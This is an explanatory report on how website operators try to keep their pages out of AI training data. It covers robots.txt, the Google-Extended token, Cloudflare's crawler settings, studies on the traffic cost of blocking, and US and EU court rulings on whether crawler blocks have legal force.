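The law paper *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that robots.txt disallows only direct scraping, which invites workarounds. An AI company can keep its own crawler away from a site and buy the text from a firm that has already collected it.

Brave advertised its search index "for assembling a data set to train AI models" in a December 2023 article, and said in an August 2025 announcement that the index helps customers "train foundation models". Some plans include the right to store the results, at $5 per 1,000 searches, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026).

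The New York Times and the publishers of three other newspapers sued Brave on 2 November 2026. When the Times requested one of its own articles through Brave's service, it got back 1,291 of the 1,295 words. A customer can therefore get enough of an article to use it for training.

The complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers, though the newspapers have not sued them. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the three other newspapers also cite a Brave blog post which said that Anthropic had used the service to train Claude 2. That would be direct evidence of this route for one model. The other customers may use the search data only to answer questions, so buying it does not establish that they trained on it.

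News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, made similar accusations in a countersuit in July 2026. Brave argues that indexing the articles and showing users snippets and summaries is fair use, an exception in US copyright law (Stempel, 2026, for Reuters). No court has ruled on this yet. A ruling against Brave could close this route for some publishers, which a server rule cannot do.

#### Copies on other websites

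A page can also reach a training set through a copy on another website, such as an archive, a partner that republishes articles or a forum where somebody has pasted the text. The original site's server doesn't receive the crawler's request for that copy.

Publishers worry most about the Internet Archive. More than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting its access by May 2026, according to a Nieman Lab analysis that Techdirt quotes. Larger publishers, including The New York Times and The Guardian, had already done so because they feared AI companies would take training data from the archive's copies. These figures don't measure how often AI companies collect pages this way. Limiting the archive's access may also leave future readers with no record of those local stories.

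### What the server's log can confirm

Refusing a crawler's request only stops this server from sending the page in reply to that request. If every GPTBot entry in the log shows a 403, no client using that name got a page from the server while the rule was in force. The operator can't tell from the log whether OpenAI already had a copy or later got one elsewhere.

The relevant log entry may also look harmless. In the canary experiment, the visits behind Claude's answers appeared in the logs as Bravebot, and some of those behind Grok's appeared as Googlebot. An operator searching for Anthropic or xAI would have missed them. If the copy came from Common Crawl, the relevant visit might be years old, and few sites keep their logs that long.

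An operator could try planting canary tokens. Seiden and colleagues think large publishers and CDNs could use the method widely, but warn that tokens must not spoil the page for readers. A newspaper, for example, can't give each visitor a different version of the facts. A scraper could also fetch the same page under several names and compare the copies to find the tokens.

A planted detail in a chatbot's answer is good evidence that a copy of the page reached the chatbot. Its absence proves little, because the chatbot may have the page without repeating the detail. Absence is even weaker evidence about training, since a model reproduces only a small part of its training text. To confirm that an opt-out had worked, a site operator would need to search the AI company's training data, including everything the company had bought or downloaded from others.

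## One crawler for search and training: Googlebot and the cost of blocking

In the canary-token experiment, every detail that Gemini repeated came from a page that Googlebot had collected. Googlebot also collects pages for Google's search index. Google fetches a page once and decides afterwards how to use the copy, so an operator who blocks Googlebot to keep pages out of Gemini also gives up the site's place in Google's search results. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by giving their training crawlers separate names.

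### Why a server cannot refuse training alone

Suppose an operator wants the page about tides to appear in Google and Apple search features but not to train either company's models. The operator can ask for this in robots.txt:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Googlebot reads robots.txt, finds no rule that keeps it out, and requests /tides.html, which the server returns with a 200. The Google-Extended line matters only later, when Google chooses which pages to train on. Google says in its documentation that its existing crawlers do the fetching and that the token works "in a control capacity". If the operator deleted the line, Googlebot would send the same request and the server would write the same log entry. A server rule therefore has no separate Google-Extended request to match, and the operator cannot tell from the log whether Google complied.

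The request can cover part of a site. In Google's example, the operator closes an archive folder to Google-Extended but leaves one item in it open.

Applebot-Extended works the same way. Applebot fetches the page, and operators use the token to ask Apple not to train on it. *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, a set of notes on a Cloudflare post, advises operators to disallow Applebot-Extended and leave Applebot alone. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs. Microsoft's Bingbot also serves both search and training, but Microsoft does not plan to support a training opt-out in robots.txt until early 2027.

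Some operators who object to AI training may not know that opting out of Google's requires a separate robots.txt line for Google-Extended. In July 2025, Cloudflare looked at the robots.txt files of the most popular sites it serves and found that 7.8 percent disallowed GPTBot, while only 5.6 percent mentioned Google-Extended.

### What Google-Extended covers

Google-Extended covers the training of future Gemini models, which run the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses that build AI applications. It also covers grounding, in which those two products look up web pages to support or check an answer. According to Marie Haynes' *Should you use Google-Extended in robots.txt*, a site that disallows the token will also not appear among the links the Gemini app recommends.

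Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* reports that Google, in response to publishers, clarified that the token does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in search.

But Search now includes AI answers, and disallowing Google-Extended does not keep a site out of them. An AI Overview is a generated answer above the ordinary results, with links to the pages it drew on. By mid-2026, about 40 percent of Google searches in the United States produced one. AI Mode, a separate part of Search, answers in the same way. Meng Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, examined archived results pages from before the end of August 2026. When a site that disallowed Google-Extended ranked in the top ten, the overview cited it 40 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for sites that blocked no AI crawlers. The two groups contain different kinds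 of site, so the gap does not mean that disallowing Google-Extended partly works.

### Leaving AI Overviews

Until 2026, an operator could keep pages out of AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that this was "not commercially viable".

On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, and to explain clearly how it uses that content (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the order protects a hobbyist's site as well as a newspaper's. The order applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's generative AI services outside Search.

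Google must also attribute publishers' content with clear links and let publishers opt out of its use in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, according to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*. Google told the regulator that it needed nine months to build controls for individual pages, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*. Those controls are therefore due in March 2027.

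The main result so far is a new setting in Search Console, Google's service for site owners. Some British owners could use it from 17 June, and Google opened it to sites worldwide on 31 August. The table is adapted from Meng Liu.

| Control | Keeps the site out of AI Overviews? | Cost in ordinary Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt, or a "noindex" tag | Yes | Pages disappear from search or lose their description |
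| A "nosnippet" or "max-snippet" tag | Yes | Listings lose their text, which costs clicks |
| Disallowing Google-Extended | No | None |
| The Search Console setting | Yes, and out of AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | None, according to Google |

Losing the text under a search listing can greatly reduce a site's traffic. When Google tried showing news publishers' listings in a similar way in 2019, the publishers' traffic fell by 45 percent, according to the CMA.

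The Search Console setting and Google-Extended control different uses of a site's content, so an operator who objects to both Gemini training and AI Overviews needs both. The Search Console setting applies to a whole domain, a subdomain or a folder.

Zyppy, a search consulting firm, tried the setting on its own site from 1 to 29 September. The site's appearances in Google's AI features fell by more than 99 percent within an hour. Shortly before the trial, AI Overviews cited Zyppy on 6 of the 10 results pages where it ranked in the top ten. During the trial, they cited it on none of the 7 pages where it ranked that high.

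Very few other sites seem to have opted out of the overviews. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Meng Liu looked for sites that kept their rank in the ordinary results but disappeared from the overviews. A week after the worldwide launch, overviews still cited more than 99.5 percent of 14,871 sites that blocked AI crawlers. By mid-November, the share of uncited sites had not risen.

Liu then followed about 22,000 blocking sites and 180,000 others on the same search terms before and after the launch. For the typical site that disallowed Google-Extended, the citation rate rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to sites that blocked nothing, from a base of about 43 percent. If many sites had left, the rate would have fallen. The result turns negative if the largest sites are given their full weight, mostly because of Amazon, PubMed Central and Reddit. But Google had probably changed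 how it chose its sources, because overviews also cited eBay, Home Depot and Quora much less often in early September, and none of those three disallowed Google-Extended.

Nearly two-thirds of the sites that disallowed Google-Extended did so with a ready-made Cloudflare file, so their owners may have had no strong view about AI Overviews. But Liu also found no decline among 3,014 publishers and news sites that had written the rule themselves.

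Site owners have reason to stay in AI Overviews because cited sites get some clicks. In ProMarket, researchers who ran an experiment with AI Overviews write that links inside them drew only about 8 percent of all clicks, and that the presence of the answer keeps people from visiting websites. A single site cannot change that by opting out, because the overview would still appear and use another source.

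### Cloudflare's settings of September 2026

Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* sorts bots into Search, Agent and Training, and customers can set a separate rule for each. Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot belong to both Search and Training, so Cloudflare had to decide which rule would apply when a customer allowed one category and blocked the other.

Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules*, published on 1 July, announced that the stricter rule would apply from 15 September. Any customer who blocked training, even with the older one-click switch, would also have blocked Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's search crawlers. The change could have removed many sites from search. Cloudflare serves nearly 20 percent of the internet, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, and about 17 percent of its sites blocked AI training.

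Cloudflare changed the plan before it took effect. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes the four Training settings that customers got instead.

| Setting for Training | GPTBot, ClaudeBot and other training-only crawlers | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Refused | Admitted, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
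| Block on pages with ads | Refused on those pages | Refused on those pages |
| Block | Refused | Refused |

Cloudflare confirms the difference between the last setting and "Disallow AI Training" on separate pages. According to the July documentation, blocking training will also block crawlers that combine it with search. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), the September announcement, presents the new setting as a way to stay discoverable in search while disallowing training. The documentation that Rijo consulted still listed only three options, not including the new one, so a customer who relied on it could have concluded that every training opt-out removes a site from Google.

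Since September, the "Block on pages with ads" setting has also refused Googlebot on those pages. A newspaper that shows ads on every article could therefore lose its articles from search and keep only pages such as its contact details, even though the setting sounds milder than "Block".

The default for new customers also changed. In August, Lee's *Say it once* announced a narrower default to replace the block on pages with ads, which had come up in the Perplexity dispute. Customers who say during sign-up that they earn money from ads start with training disallowed, and everyone else starts with no blocks.

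#### Conditions for letting a mixed-purpose crawler in

Cloudflare calls Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot "Accountable", a label for mixed-purpose crawlers that it admits under "Disallow AI Training". Lee gave four conditions in August:

- The crawler's owner respects a request in robots.txt not to train.
- Sites can opt out of AI summaries.
- Site owners can see which of their pages were available for training, along with figures on how the pages did in search.
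- The company can show publicly that opting out of training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

Bingbot got the label before it met the robots.txt condition as Lee worded it, since Microsoft's support is not due until early 2027. Until then, a site with "Disallow AI Training" sends Bingbot its pages with a rule that Microsoft does not read. An operator who cannot accept that would have to block Bingbot and lose Bing's search traffic.

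Even with Google and Apple, the setting blocks some crawlers and only asks others not to use the page for training. Cloudflare blocks GPTBot at its own servers, whatever OpenAI does, but it lets Googlebot fetch the page and relies on Google to keep the page out of training. As Rijo observes, Cloudflare does not dwell on this difference in its announcement.

Cloudflare's Bot Preference Sync feature writes the request by adding lines to the top of the site's robots.txt, leaving the existing ones in place. It uses the settings for the three categories but ignores custom firewall rules. If a publisher has licensed its articles to one AI company and allows that company's crawler through a custom rule, the generated robots.txt may still disallow it. Lee suggests that these customers turn the feature off and edit the file themselves.

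An operator without Cloudflare can get much the same result as "Disallow AI Training" by refusing GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot in nginx or Apache and adding the two control tokens to robots.txt. Google intends to support a shared training token.

### What blocking costs in readers

Large news publishers began to disallow AI crawlers in mid-2023. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) estimates what then happened to their traffic. It covers 30 large news sites, including CNN, The New York Times and the BBC, and uses archived copies of robots.txt to find the week each site first disallowed an AI crawler. Of the 30 sites, 24 eventually did.

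The researchers could not simply compare a site's traffic before and after the block, because a quiet month for news would look like an effect of blocking. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at sites that had blocked) − (change at sites that had not)

The comparison group contained sites that never blocked and sites that had not blocked yet. If visits fell 5 percent at sites that had just blocked and rose 2 percent at the comparison sites over the same weeks, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 7 percent. The main analysis stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, which affected traffic everywhere.

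Zhao and Berman ran the analysis on three sources of traffic data. The table shows the estimated effect within six weeks of a block, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Traffic data | Change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The similar estimates are some evidence of a real loss. The researchers also repeated the analysis with made-up blocking dates. In two of the three tests, none of the 50 random draws produced a loss as large as the original estimate. Of the 24 sites, 19 had changed nothing else in robots.txt around the time of the block.

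There is still reason to doubt that blocking reduces readership. Comscore's figures are the best measure of human readers because they come from a panel of American households, but the interval for the estimated effect includes zero. SimilarWeb's figures may include bot visits, which would fall after a block even if no readers left. In a longer follow-up, the effect stopped being statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The researchers also found no loss among news sites ranked 101 to 500.

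PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers backfired* reported an estimated loss of 23 percent, taken from an earlier version of the paper that used data up to June 2025. The estimate fell by two-thirds when the researchers changed the period and the method, so it may well change again.

It is also hard to explain how a block on training could reduce readership so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But a company usually needs months to train and release a model, so blocking GPTBot could hardly have changed ChatGPT's answers within six weeks. Blocking a search crawler or a user-triggered fetcher could have changed them that quickly. The study cannot separate these effects, because it counts a publisher as blocking from its first rule against any AI crawler.

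A study by Yu-Kai Lin separates the effects of blocking search crawlers and training crawlers. According to Meng Liu's summary, news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they blocked its training crawler. This supports the usual advice to block the training crawler (GPTBot) and allow the search crawler (OAI-SearchBot).

#### Crawls and referrals

A site owner can also judge the cost of blocking by how many readers a company sends for the pages it takes. Cloudflare compares how many pages a company's crawlers request with how many visits come from links on that company's services. *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking* gives these ratios for June 2025, and the last column is calculated from them.

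| Company | Pages crawled per visit sent | Visits per million pages crawled |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 | About 71,400 |
| OpenAI | 1,700 | About 590 |
| Anthropic | 73,000 | About 14 |

At these rates, a site that blocked all of Anthropic's crawlers would lose almost no readers, while a site that blocked Google would lose one visit for every 14 pages crawled. The figures do not directly contradict Zhao and Berman, because referral counts leave out readers who see a newspaper's name in a chatbot's answer and later type in its address.

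The ratios cannot show the value of a single crawler either, because they combine all of a company's crawlers, and training crawlers make many of the requests but produce no links. If a site blocked ClaudeBot but allowed Claude-SearchBot, Anthropic's ratio for that site would improve even with no extra visitors. The figures are also from mid-2025, and AI search has grown since then, but more recent research that Meng Liu cites still found that people followed a link to another site in only 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches.

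Most sites probably lose little by blocking a training-only crawler. But a site that blocks Googlebot could lose most of its search visitors, which is clearly why so few do it. According to Rijo, under 1 percent of Cloudflare's sites block search crawlers.

### Other search engines, archives and researchers

Blocking Googlebot can also remove a site from services outside Google. Brave, which Claude uses for web search, promises not to crawl pages that block Googlebot, so Fox (2026) warns in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that blocking Googlebot also blocks Brave. An operator who blocks Googlebot only to keep a site out of Gemini could also remove the site from Claude's answers, even if it allows all three of Anthropic's bots.

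The effect of blocking Googlebot may depend on how the operator does it. Brave can read a rule for Googlebot in robots.txt, but it cannot see a 403 that a server sends only to Googlebot. Grok, Perplexity and the other chatbots that relied on Googlebot's copies in the canary-token experiment could also lose access to the site. Some operators would welcome that, but others would not have intended it.

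Web archives can lose access when publishers tighten their rules against AI. Three of the sites that Zhao and Berman studied, all owned by News Corp, also disallowed crawlers that the researchers call archival within weeks of blocking AI crawlers. One of these was ia_archiver, a name long associated with the Internet Archive. Hundreds of American local news sites now limit the archive's access, which suggests that these three sites were not unusual, though three are too few to show a trend on their own.

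Researchers depend on the same archived copies. Zhao and Berman got their robots.txt files from the HTTP Archive, which records how websites are built, and counted publishers' pages with the Internet Archive. Meng Liu took robots.txt files from Common Crawl and used the Internet Archive for large sites that Common Crawl lacked. Liu had to leave out 16 percent of the observations because the sites had no copy in either archive. Some may have been missing for other reasons, but each site that blocks both archives makes such studies less complete, including studies of whether blocking works.

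A research team that runs its own crawler has a different problem, because few site operators will recognise the crawler's name. Chen and colleagues found that popular sites refused a client with the made-up name "researchbot" about eleven times as often as one that called itself Firefox.

Operators face the same difficulty with Common Crawl as with Googlebot. Its crawler, CCBot, makes one copy of a page that a linguist and an AI company can both download, so blocking CCBot denies that copy to both.

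## Whether a refusal has legal force: Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

An operator who admits Googlebot and disallows Google-Extended relies on Google to keep a promise. If an AI company breaks such a promise or ignores robots.txt, the operator can sue. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI in New York, partly under a US law against breaking digital locks. It lost that part of the case because the judge held that robots.txt does not control access to a page. An operator whose server refuses the request has a better argument, though no court appears to have ruled on a plain 403 response to an AI crawler.

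In the European Union, by contrast, copyright owners can forbid text and data mining by reserving that right in machine-readable form. A line in robots.txt does this more clearly than a 403 response.

### The claim under section 1201

Ziff Davis owns more than 45 publications and brands, including CNET, Mashable and IGN, and generally lets people read them without paying. It alleged that OpenAI had copied its articles into training data, and that GPTBot had scraped its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it.

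Besides ordinary copyright infringement, Ziff Davis relied on section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which is part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section forbids anyone to circumvent "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A publisher has to establish two things:

- The measure controls access. In its ordinary operation, a visitor has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.
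- The defendant circumvented it. Descrambling and decrypting count, and so does avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure without the owner's authority.

In a later case under the same section, Google sought damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. If a court counted each fetched page as one act, the operator of a crawler that took 10,000 pages would owe $2 million to $25 million at those rates.

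### The ruling on robots.txt

Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the section 1201 claim on 15 December 2025 (*Opinion & Order*). He assumed that Ziff Davis's factual allegations were true, as judges must at this stage, so the ruling does not establish whether GPTBot ignored the files.

Stein gave two reasons, either of which would have been enough. First, robots.txt does not control access to a page, because a crawler can fetch the page without supplying any information or completing any process. He compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign on a lawn. Second, disregarding a request is not circumvention, which in his view requires disabling or voiding the measure, in a way comparable to decrypting a work or breaking into a computer system. The robots.txt standard supports him, since Koster and colleagues wrote in it that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

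Ziff Davis cited *Healthcare Advocates*, a 2007 decision in which a Pennsylvania court treated robots.txt as a technological measure. Stein distinguished that case because the file there had stopped people from viewing archived pages through the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The Pennsylvania court had also warned against applying its finding to robots.txt in general.

Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt, found that obeying the files hindered its work, and reconfigured GPTBot to bypass them. This was a better argument than the first, because turning off a crawler's default compliance with robots.txt looks more like disabling a lock. In a second *Opinion & Order* (2025), three days after the first, Stein refused the amendment as futile. He reasoned that robots.txt has no effect unless the crawler's maker chooses to read and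 follow it, so its instructions remain "precatory", or only requests. On the facts alleged, OpenAI had changed only its own software, not anything on Ziff Davis's servers.

The ruling appears to be the latest on the section 1201 claim. It does not bind other courts, and publishers can still sue on other grounds. For example, OpenAI had not asked Stein to dismiss the claim that training on the articles infringed copyright. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding* that the opinion doesn't answer the most important questions about robots.txt because it addresses only section 1201.

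Reddit sued Anthropic on different grounds in a California state court in June 2025. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) in another case, the claims were breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interference with property such as servers) and unfair competition. Some of these are risky because federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim for that reason.

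### Two lawsuits over Google's bot check

Two 2026 cases concern a stronger measure than robots.txt. SerpApi, a Texas company, automatically collects Google's search results and sells them. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends a JavaScript challenge to unrecognized visitors. A person's browser solves it without the person noticing, but most automated clients fail and get no results. Google alleged that SerpApi got around SearchGuard by making its queries look human and by reusing one solved challenge in other browsers.

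Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity over Reddit posts that appeared in those search results. On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer, who sits in the same court as Stein, allowed most of Reddit's section 1201 claims to proceed. SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that a measure cannot control access if people can freely read the same content. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a door for residents but not for other visitors. This helps operators of public sites, because a rule against crawlers nearly always leaves the page open to people using browsers.

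Engelmayer also found it plausible that SerpApi had circumvented SearchGuard, based on allegations that it used proxies and fake user-agent strings, among other things. Perplexity could be liable too, since Reddit alleged that Perplexity had run the queries itself.

On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi for two reasons. Many search results contain no copyrighted work, and for those that do contain one, Google had not shown that the copyright owners authorized SearchGuard. She accepted, however, that Google had adequately alleged circumvention. Google amended its complaint, and she dismissed it again on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that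 she gave Google until 30 November to try again and did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

The two judges disagreed less than their rulings suggest. Reddit had described licensing terms that required Google to protect its data, while Google had at first said only that it had licenses. Pixel Envy's *SerpApi’s Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails* quotes a report that Engelmayer thought it impractical to expect companies to update their contracts for every new security method.

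Someone who writes all the pages on their own site would not face Google's difficulty, because they own the copyright and can authorize the block. If the site uses a CDN, Engelmayer's reasoning suggests that the owner's general instruction to keep crawlers out would be enough. Authorization is harder to establish for a forum. SerpApi (2026) argued in an August motion that Reddit does not own its users' posts and that Google had not shown that those users authorized SearchGuard. A forum's operator could reduce this risk by obtaining the authority from users in the user agreement.

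Both cases are at an early stage. Neither judge has decided on evidence that SearchGuard controls access or that SerpApi circumvented it.

### Four harder examples

An operator can refuse a crawler by name, refuse it by address, make every visitor solve a puzzle, or require a login. Courts have not ruled on how section 1201 applies to the first three methods when they are used against AI crawlers, and questions remain even about a login.

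#### A 403 for a named crawler

If example.com returns a 403 to GPTBot, the page about tides never leaves the server. This avoids Stein's main objection to robots.txt, that it depends on OpenAI's cooperation. To get the page, a client has to send a user-agent string that is not on the blocklist, and an operator could argue that this string is the "information" the statute requires. If GPTBot received a 403 and then requested the page again as Chrome, the false name would resemble the fake strings in Reddit's complaint.

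The opposing argument is that almost any other string gets past the name filter. A site chooses a password and gives it to approved visitors, whereas the filter only blocks visitors that give a name on its list. A crawler that had called itself Chrome from the start would never have been refused, so its owner could say that it had bypassed nothing. The fake strings in the Reddit case were also part of an alleged scheme to defeat SearchGuard, which tests visitors instead of relying on the names they give.

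A name filter is therefore easier to defend as an access control than robots.txt, but it is probably the weakest of the four. The operator's best evidence would be a log showing that the company's crawler got a 403 under its own name and that the company then fetched the same page under another name. Cloudflare said it saw this pattern in its test of Perplexity.

#### An address block

A crawler's operator needs another network or a proxy to get past an address block, which is a more deliberate step than changing a line of text. Reddit's allegations against SerpApi included the use of proxies.

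However, an address block admits every visitor from outside the listed ranges without requiring anything from them. Companies also use several networks for ordinary reasons, so a request from an unlisted address does not prove evasion. Engelmayer treated the proxies as one of several methods for getting past SearchGuard, so he did not decide whether changing addresses to avoid a simple block would be circumvention.

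#### A proof-of-work page

Anubis, the software that makes a browser solve a computing puzzle, fits the statute's wording more closely. The browser has to apply a process and return the result before it gets the page, much as with SearchGuard.

A defendant could reply that the puzzle lets in anyone who does the calculation, so it does not select visitors, and that operators install it to protect their servers, not their copyright. SerpApi's lawyers made a similar point about Google's system, noting that it was called "SearchGuard," not "CopyrightGuard."

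Even if the puzzle does control access, a crawler that solves it, as Codeberg reported some do, may not have circumvented anything, because it has done what the page requires. The case for circumvention would be stronger if a crawler solved the puzzle once and copied the resulting cookie to a thousand other clients, because Gonzalez Rogers accepted a comparable allegation by Google against SerpApi as adequate.

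#### A login

A password is the clearest example of information that a visitor must supply with the owner's authority. SerpApi stressed in its August motion that reading public search results "requires no user account, password, or credential". A crawler that broke into a subscriber-only archive would be much closer to the computer break-in that Stein described.

If anyone can sign up for an account, the crawler's owner can enter with its own password. The operator's objection is then to what the company does with the copies, which section 1201(a) does not cover. Engelmayer dismissed a separate claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard blocks access but does not control what people do with content once they have it. The same would be true of an ordinary login, so the operator would have to rely on the account's terms of use or on copyright itself.

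A person may also let an AI agent use the site for them. The federal appeals court for the western states considered this in a case about Perplexity's shopping assistant on Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court thought Amazon's claims were likely to fail under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

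The judges limited their holding to that law and that assistant, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The holding would be of little use to a company that runs its training crawler on its own machines.

### The European reservation of rights

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means analyzing them automatically to extract information. European courts have so far treated AI training as a form of such mining. Under article 4(3), the permission does not apply if the copyright owner has "expressly reserved" this use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" (quoted in W3C, 2025).

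The robots.txt file that Stein called a request can therefore have legal consequences in Europe. The site owner doesn't have to show that the file would have stopped the crawler. If the file counts as a valid reservation, a company that copies the page anyway can't rely on article 4 and needs another legal basis. Article 3 provides one for scientific research, and a reservation doesn't affect it.

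#### What the code of practice adds

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including these reservations. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, describes how they can do so. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) led the work on its copyright chapter.

Companies that sign the chapter commit to following robots.txt when they crawl for training data. The commitment also covers crawlers they use indirectly, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published*, so a signatory could not avoid it by hiring a contractor. Signatories separately promise not to circumvent effective technological protection measures.

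The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) tied its robots.txt commitment to RFC 9309, which lets a crawler treat a 403 response for robots.txt as permission to crawl. An operator who blocks a signatory's crawler from robots.txt may therefore lose the commitment's protection.

Signatories must also respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs, but it is not settled which ones qualify. Candidates include TDMRep, a protocol designed for article 4(3), and labels embedded in image files. A European Commission consultation closed on 9 January 2026. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission planned to discuss the options with the interested groups, publish a list of generally agreed protocols and review it at least every two years. The Commission does not appear to have published the list yet.

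#### Kneschke v. LAION

The leading German case concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke. LAION, a nonprofit in Hamburg, compiled a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and text. It had downloaded the photograph from a stock agency's website, which prohibited automatic downloading and scraping, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*

Kneschke lost twice, but the two courts disagreed about the agency's notice. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg decided the case under the research exception and suggested that the notice, written in ordinary language, was probably a valid reservation. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court held that it was not valid. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that the appeal judges did not consider ordinary language machine-readable in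 2021, when LAION used the picture.

The appeal court asked whether software could process the reservation automatically, and found that Kneschke had not shown that it could in the second half of 2021 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION*, 2025). Language models can now interpret a sentence such as "no scraping" far more reliably, so a court might decide differently about a page copied today. The case is pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

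Both courts also applied the research exception. According to the translation in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), the first court held that publishing a free dataset was non-commercial even if others used it commercially. A site's reservation may therefore not keep its pages out of a research dataset that AI companies can download, but a company that makes its own copies for training would still need a legal basis for doing so.

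Courts elsewhere have also disagreed. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a Dutch ruling from late 2024 that required that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, and a Danish ruling from October 2025 that accepted a prohibition in a publicly accessible web policy. Neither case concerned AI training.

### Does a bare 403 count as a reservation?

No European court appears to have decided whether a site validly reserves its rights by returning a 403 to GPTBot for every page, without a "Disallow" line or any other notice.

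One argument for giving a refusal legal force is that software reads status codes easily, which would satisfy the Dutch test. Another is that the operator had to choose GPTBot by name, and GPTBot collects pages for training, so the purpose of the rule is fairly clear to anyone who sees it.

But OpenAI cannot see the rule. It receives only a 403, which a server also sends when a firewall is misconfigured or a site excludes visitors from a certain country, so it is hard to call a 403 an express reservation. A company that gets the page from Common Crawl would not even receive the 403. The operator could add a sentence to the error message reserving the right to text and data mining, but after the Hamburg ruling a court might not accept ordinary language as machine-readable.

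A "Disallow" line is only a request that a crawler not fetch a page, and it does not mention mining either. Signatories to the code have nevertheless agreed to follow such requests, and the shared training token of October 2026 addresses AI training directly.

A 403 might also help an operator argue that the page was not "lawfully accessible" to the crawler, since Article 4 covers only works that are. The company could answer that anyone can open the same page in a browser without paying or signing in. If the crawler returned under a false name, the operator could also cite the commitment in the code not to circumvent effective technological measures, but a court would then have to decide whether blocking crawlers by name is effective, as it would under section 1201.

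For now, an operator with readers or rights in Europe also has a legal reason to keep robots.txt readable and to save dated copies of the file. Kneschke lost on the reservation of rights because he could not show that it was machine-readable when the copying took place. A server log in which a verified crawler fetches robots.txt and then a disallowed page would be good evidence that the crawler's owner had received the reservation.

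## A shared request instead of a block: the AI training token of October 2026

Site operators who want to ask AI companies not to train on their sites have had to list each company's crawler or control token in robots.txt and add new ones as they appear. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single group of lines addressed to all of them. Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted the proposal to the IETF that day and wrote that his company had begun to implement it.

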